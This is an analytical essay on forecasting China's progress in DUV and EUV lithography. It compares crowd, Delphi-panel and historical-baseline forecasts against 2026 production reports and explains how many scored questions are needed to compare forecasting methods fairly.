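In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative put two questions to the volunteers on its crowd forecasting platform. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organization would produce immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether one would produce EUV machines that could process at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030.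 Each threshold was about half the speed of ASML's latest model. Machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstration didn't count.

Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped develop the questions, chose lithography machines because American export controls explicitly target them. She told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that her team would compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts. When forecasting closed at the end of November, the crowd put the chance at 37% for the DUV machines and 45% for the EUV machines.

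RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares these forecasts with those of an expert workshop that used the Delphi method. According to ThinkTankWeekly's (2026) summary, the two groups named similar factors, and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate.

That result must concern the DUV question, because the EUV question stays open until 2030. No Chinese machine is known to have met the criteria by the first deadline. The company Yuliangsheng had a prototype in testing in 2025, but the rules excluded prototypes. The crowd's Brier score was therefore 0.37² = 0.137, and the experts did better if their probability was below 37%. The summary says the experts emphasised the short timeframe, so they presumably thought 13 months was too little time.

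The comparison also depends on which day's crowd forecast is used. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows the crowd at 25% in early November, less than four weeks before the close. That forecast would have scored 0.063. An expert group that said 30% would have scored 0.09, better than the crowd's closing forecast but worse than its early November one.

RAND had told the volunteers that it wouldn't score either question, because it was interested in a longer time horizon, so they had less reason to be careful than forecasters on the platform's ordinary questions. Doing slightly better than a crowd whose forecasts weren't scored is weak evidence for Delphi, and it comes from only one event.

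### ASML's history as a baseline

The RAND volunteers gave probabilities for fixed dates. Other forecasters have tried to estimate the date itself, which requires deciding what counts as success.

In 2021, CSET asked seven semiconductor experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. "Competitive" could mean selling machines abroad, matching ASML's quality, or just making a profit. The experts also rated what was holding China back. They ranked skilled people first, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. Later evidence supports that ranking. In 2025, people in China's EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

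Metaculus has a question on when China will manufacture EUV equipment domestically. A single prototype might meet its criterion of a "fully functional EUV lithography machine" many years before any factory could use such machines in volume. The AI Futures Project, which describes both of these efforts, thought they were too loosely worded. In June 2026, it published its own forecast with the publication The Substrate.

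The AI Futures forecast has two milestones. The first is Chinese immersion machines making 7-nanometre chips in large-scale commercial use, and the second is Chinese EUV machines doing the same for chips of 5 nanometres or better. For each, the forecasters measured how long ASML or the whole industry had taken, then added that interval to a date in China's own programme. In the industry method, they counted from when each side began working on the technology. In the product method, they matched China's best machine to an old ASML model and assumed that China would need as long as ASML did from there.

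| Machine and method | Interval in the original development | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to 7-nanometre production (2018) | 2002, founding of the lithography company SMEE | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first machine of that type | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 8 years, from 2007 to ASML's first machine capable of 7 nanometres (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
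| DUV, product | 11 years, from 2007 to 2018 | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, from the first commercial consortium (1997) to 5-nanometre production (2020) | 2015, a national industrial plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, from 1997 to 2020 | 2021, when Huawei and others stepped up their work | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration tools to 2020 | 2025, the EUV prototype | 2037 |
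| EUV, product | 14 years, from the 2006 tools to 2020 | 2025, the EUV prototype | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each range as the median, and concludes that forecasters should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then adjust.

There are good reasons to adjust them in both directions. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, so they can skip steps such as the time ASML spent on liquid xenon as a source of EUV light before it turned to tin droplets. Chinese developers can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and take apart its machines. On the other hand, Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to risk their output on inferior domestic machines, and a machine improves mainly through use in a working factory. ASML could also rely on suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers. The AI Futures Project doesn't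 put numbers on any of this, so two people could accept its whole analysis and still make forecasts five years apart.

A baseline built on how long ASML took to develop EUV machines also leaves out the possibility that a Chinese effort will fail or have to start again, because ASML is the company that succeeded. Canon and Nikon both tried to develop them and fell short. SMEE has already had one such failure with a 90-nanometre machine, which it prototyped in 2011 and hasn't sold commercially since.

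A milestone that China has already reached provides a rough check on the industry method. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 16 years after the first DUV research tool and 13 years after its own first DUV machine. Adding those intervals to SMEE's dates of 2002 and 2011 gives a predicted date of 2018 or 2024 for the first Chinese immersion machine. The chipmaker SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng in 2025. On this evidence, China has been one to seven years slower than ASML's timetable, even though it could copy existing technology. It may go faster from here, but anyone who forecasts an earlier date than the baseline has to explain why copying hasn't already made China faster than ASML was.

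### Estimates from the industry

People close to the industry have given shorter forecasts, but most of them are harder to interpret. In 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the ban on EUV exports would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce. If he meant that China would reach ASML's 2019 position, when commercial EUV production began, 10 to 15 years after ASML did, the range is 2029 to 2034. If he meant 10 to 15 years from when he spoke, the range is 2034 to 2039.

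In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Patel's EUV forecast could therefore come true in 2030 with large-scale production still more than a decade away, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the AI Futures dates.

Some forecasts have already gone wrong. In March 2025, TechPowerUp's *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* reported that an EUV system being tested at a Huawei site would start trial production in the third quarter of that year and mass manufacturing in 2026. That December, Reuters described a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory that produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. According to Asia Times, Reuters' sources said that Beijing was aiming for chips in 2028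 but that 2030 was more realistic.

Even the more realistic date would be too late for RAND's second question, which requires a machine that can process 90 wafers an hour to exist before 2030. The crowd's 45% therefore looks much too high, though the volunteers made that forecast a year before anyone reported the prototype. Someone who trusts the ASML baseline might answer 5%. If no such machine appears in time, that person will score 0.0025 and the crowd 0.20. If one does, the scores will be 0.90 and 0.30.

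### The news of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, the Reuters report as carried by The Straits Times, relies on one unnamed source. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan of registered capital, two state-owned shareholders and no website. It has absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

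ASML's shares fell by about 8% on the first report, so investors evidently hadn't expected it. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, whose forecast was about a month old.

The same reports also give reasons for caution. Reuters' source said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware explains that the first units will go to SMIC and two other chipmakers for trials on production lines, not for volume production. Nobody has published the machines' speed, while ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* adds that the Chinese machines are less reliable than ASML's and depend on critical foreign parts, most notably from Japan. If Japan stopped supplying those parts, production could stall,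 so the machines don't yet free China from export controls.

An industry expert who spoke anonymously to the Russian news site The Insider was more dismissive. The expert said SMEE had been promising a 28-nanometre machine "in six months" for about ten years, and the most advanced one it had produced in series was a 90-nanometre machine. By that account, the announcement was mostly about publicity and long-term prospects.

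SMEE's record is a good reason to discount announcements from Chinese toolmakers in general. But this report described deliveries to named chipmakers. That is closer to the evidence the AI Futures Project had told its readers to watch for, which was whether Chinese factories use domestic machines to process real wafers. That evidence will exist only if the factories keep using the machines after the trials. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment, which seems about right.

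### How much the news should change the forecast

ChinaTechNews used the words "at the earliest" for a forecast whose ranges began in 2032. It also compared two different milestones: the AI Futures Project had forecast when Chinese machines would make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale, whereas Aishengna has only started to build a handful of machines, which its customers have yet to test. That handful is about 4% of the number of immersion machines ASML ships in a typical year. Even if Aishengna meets its 2027 target of 25 machines, they will add only about 7% to the 343 that Chinese-owned factories had already imported.

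Under the product method, the news could still make the AI Futures forecast one year earlier. The forecasters knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027, and they expected its machine to resemble one that ASML introduced in 2009. ASML's first machine capable of 7 nanometres came six years after that one, and large-scale production with such machines came after nine. The old forecast range was 2033 to 2036. If Aishengna's machine is as good as ASML's 2009 machine and has arrived in 2026, the new range is 2032 to 2035.

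If the machine is only as good as ASML's first immersion model from 2004, the intervals are 11 and 14 years, and the range becomes 2037 to 2040. The same announcement would then move the forecast four years later, because it would show that China's best machine was less advanced than the forecasters had assumed.

Press reports point to the better machine. Tom's Hardware says it can reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several. But making 7-nanometre chips that way depends on how precisely the machine lines up each exposure with the last, and on how quickly it works. If a layer needs four exposures, a machine that processes 140 wafers an hour finishes that layer on only 35 an hour. The company hasn't published the machine's alignment precision or speed, so outsiders can't tell which range applies.

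UBS analysts estimate that Chinese DUV could reach high-volume production in two to five years, or between about 2028 and 2031, which is earlier than either range. But "high-volume production" could mean making many lithography machines or making many 7-nanometre chips with them. If Aishengna were making 100 machines a year by 2031, but factories used them only for older kinds of chip, UBS would be right in the first sense and the AI Futures dates could still be right.

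### Whose forecast was right

The following table sets out what each forecast requires and where it stands after the July reports, assuming those reports are true.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET survey | China has an internationally competitive lithography industry | No, on any ordinary reading |
| RAND's first question | A Chinese immersion machine processes 140 wafers an hour, outside research and demonstration, before 2026 | No |
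| The same question with a deadline one year later | As above, before 2027 | Nobody can tell without the machine's speed |
| AI Futures, DUV | Chinese machines make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale | No |
| Metaculus | China makes a "fully functional" EUV machine | Arguable, since the prototype makes light but no chips |
| RAND's second question | A Chinese EUV machine processes 90 wafers an hour before 2030 | Still open |

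The third row is the most troubling for an organiser because RAND wrote its question carefully. The question specified a speed, excluded prototypes and listed the kinds of source that would count, which were news, industry reports and company announcements. But Aishengna has announced nothing. Excluding prototypes also causes trouble, because a machine on trial at SMIC might be a commercial product that the customer is checking before it pays, or a prototype on loan. RAND's volunteers avoided this argument only because the deadline fell seven months before the news.

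A small change in the question's wording could make the crowd's forecast look very accurate. If the chance of success is the same every month, a 37% chance within 13 months means even odds within about 19.5 months. Counting from the end of November 2024, that gives mid-July 2026, two weeks before the reports of mass production came out. Someone who remembers RAND's question as "When will China start making DUV machines?" could conclude that the crowd got the date almost exactly right and that the ASML baseline was off by nearly a decade. But there is no evidence that China has met the requirement of 140 wafers an hour.

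Looser wording would have counted machines that have no bearing on AI chips. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* examines a Chinese machine that draws circuits with an electron beam. It needs no mask and adapts quickly to new designs, but it draws them point by point, which is far too slow for mass-producing chips. A question about whether China would build an "advanced lithography machine" might have resolved "yes" because of this machine.

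RAND could have relied less on company announcements by asking about things that outsiders can see. One is whether a Chinese chipmaker places a second order for the machines, since a chipmaker that has tried a bad machine won't want more unless the government insists. Another is which machines printed a given chip, if engineers can establish that by taking it apart. Both are less precise than a speed in wafers per hour, but harder for a secretive company to withhold.

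### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that Delphi really is better than a crowd, by 0.05 on the Brier score. That would be a useful gain. On RAND's first question, it would have meant saying 29% instead of 37%. As with two individual forecasters, though, a tester needs many settled questions to tell such an advantage from chance. If *s* is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question and *d* is the true average advantage, the number of independent questions is

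*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*]²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits how often the tester will find a difference between two equally good methods. The 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *s* is 0.2, which is plausible but not measured, detecting an advantage of 0.05 takes about 125 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 780.

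Only one question in RAND's comparison has been settled. With the same *s*, a difference on a single question would have to exceed about 0.39 to be distinguishable from chance. The crowd scored 0.137, so even if the experts had given a probability of zero, they would have beaten it by only 0.137. No workshop forecast about DUV machines could therefore have shown that Delphi was the better method.

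Adding more questions about Chinese lithography would help much less than it seems to, because the same surprise would affect many of them. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 125 questions are worth about 17. The value can never rise above 1/*r*, which is 20 here, however many questions the organiser writes. Twenty independent questions are enough to detect an advantage of about 0.125, which is larger than anyone should expect from a change of procedure.

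The questions therefore have to cover different subjects. An organiser could write five on each of 40 subjects, such as lithography, Chinese electricity prices and Indian elections. If questions on the same subject had a correlation of 0.15 and those on different subjects had none, these 200 questions would give as much information as 125 independent ones. Most wouldn't concern a rival's AI at all, so the organiser would have to assume that whichever method did better on the full set would also do better on questions about China's chips. By comparison, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted 124 questions on its platform in all of 2024.

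The exercise would take a lot of expert time. If 12 experts each spent a total of half an hour on each question over two rounds, 125 questions would take 750 hours, and 200 would take 1,200.

RAND compared experts in a Delphi workshop with volunteers on a website, so if the experts had won convincingly, nobody could have said whether the method or their expertise was responsible. A better design would recruit both experts and volunteers and randomly assign half of each to Delphi and half to the website. Comparing experts with experts, and volunteers with volunteers, would then isolate the effect of the method. The four groups should be the same size, and the organiser would need several panels of each kind, because one persuasive member could affect all of a single panel's answers.

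All the groups should see the same evidence and know that they will be scored. The organiser should decide beforehand when to record the crowd's forecast, ideally on the day the Delphi panels finish, because choosing the time later could determine which group wins. The record should include the Delphi panels' first-round average and a simple baseline like the one from ASML's history. That baseline was available to everyone for RAND's first question, since the industry calculation for DUV uses no fact later than 2018. A forecaster who had done the calculation in 2024 would have had good reason to forecast well below 37%.
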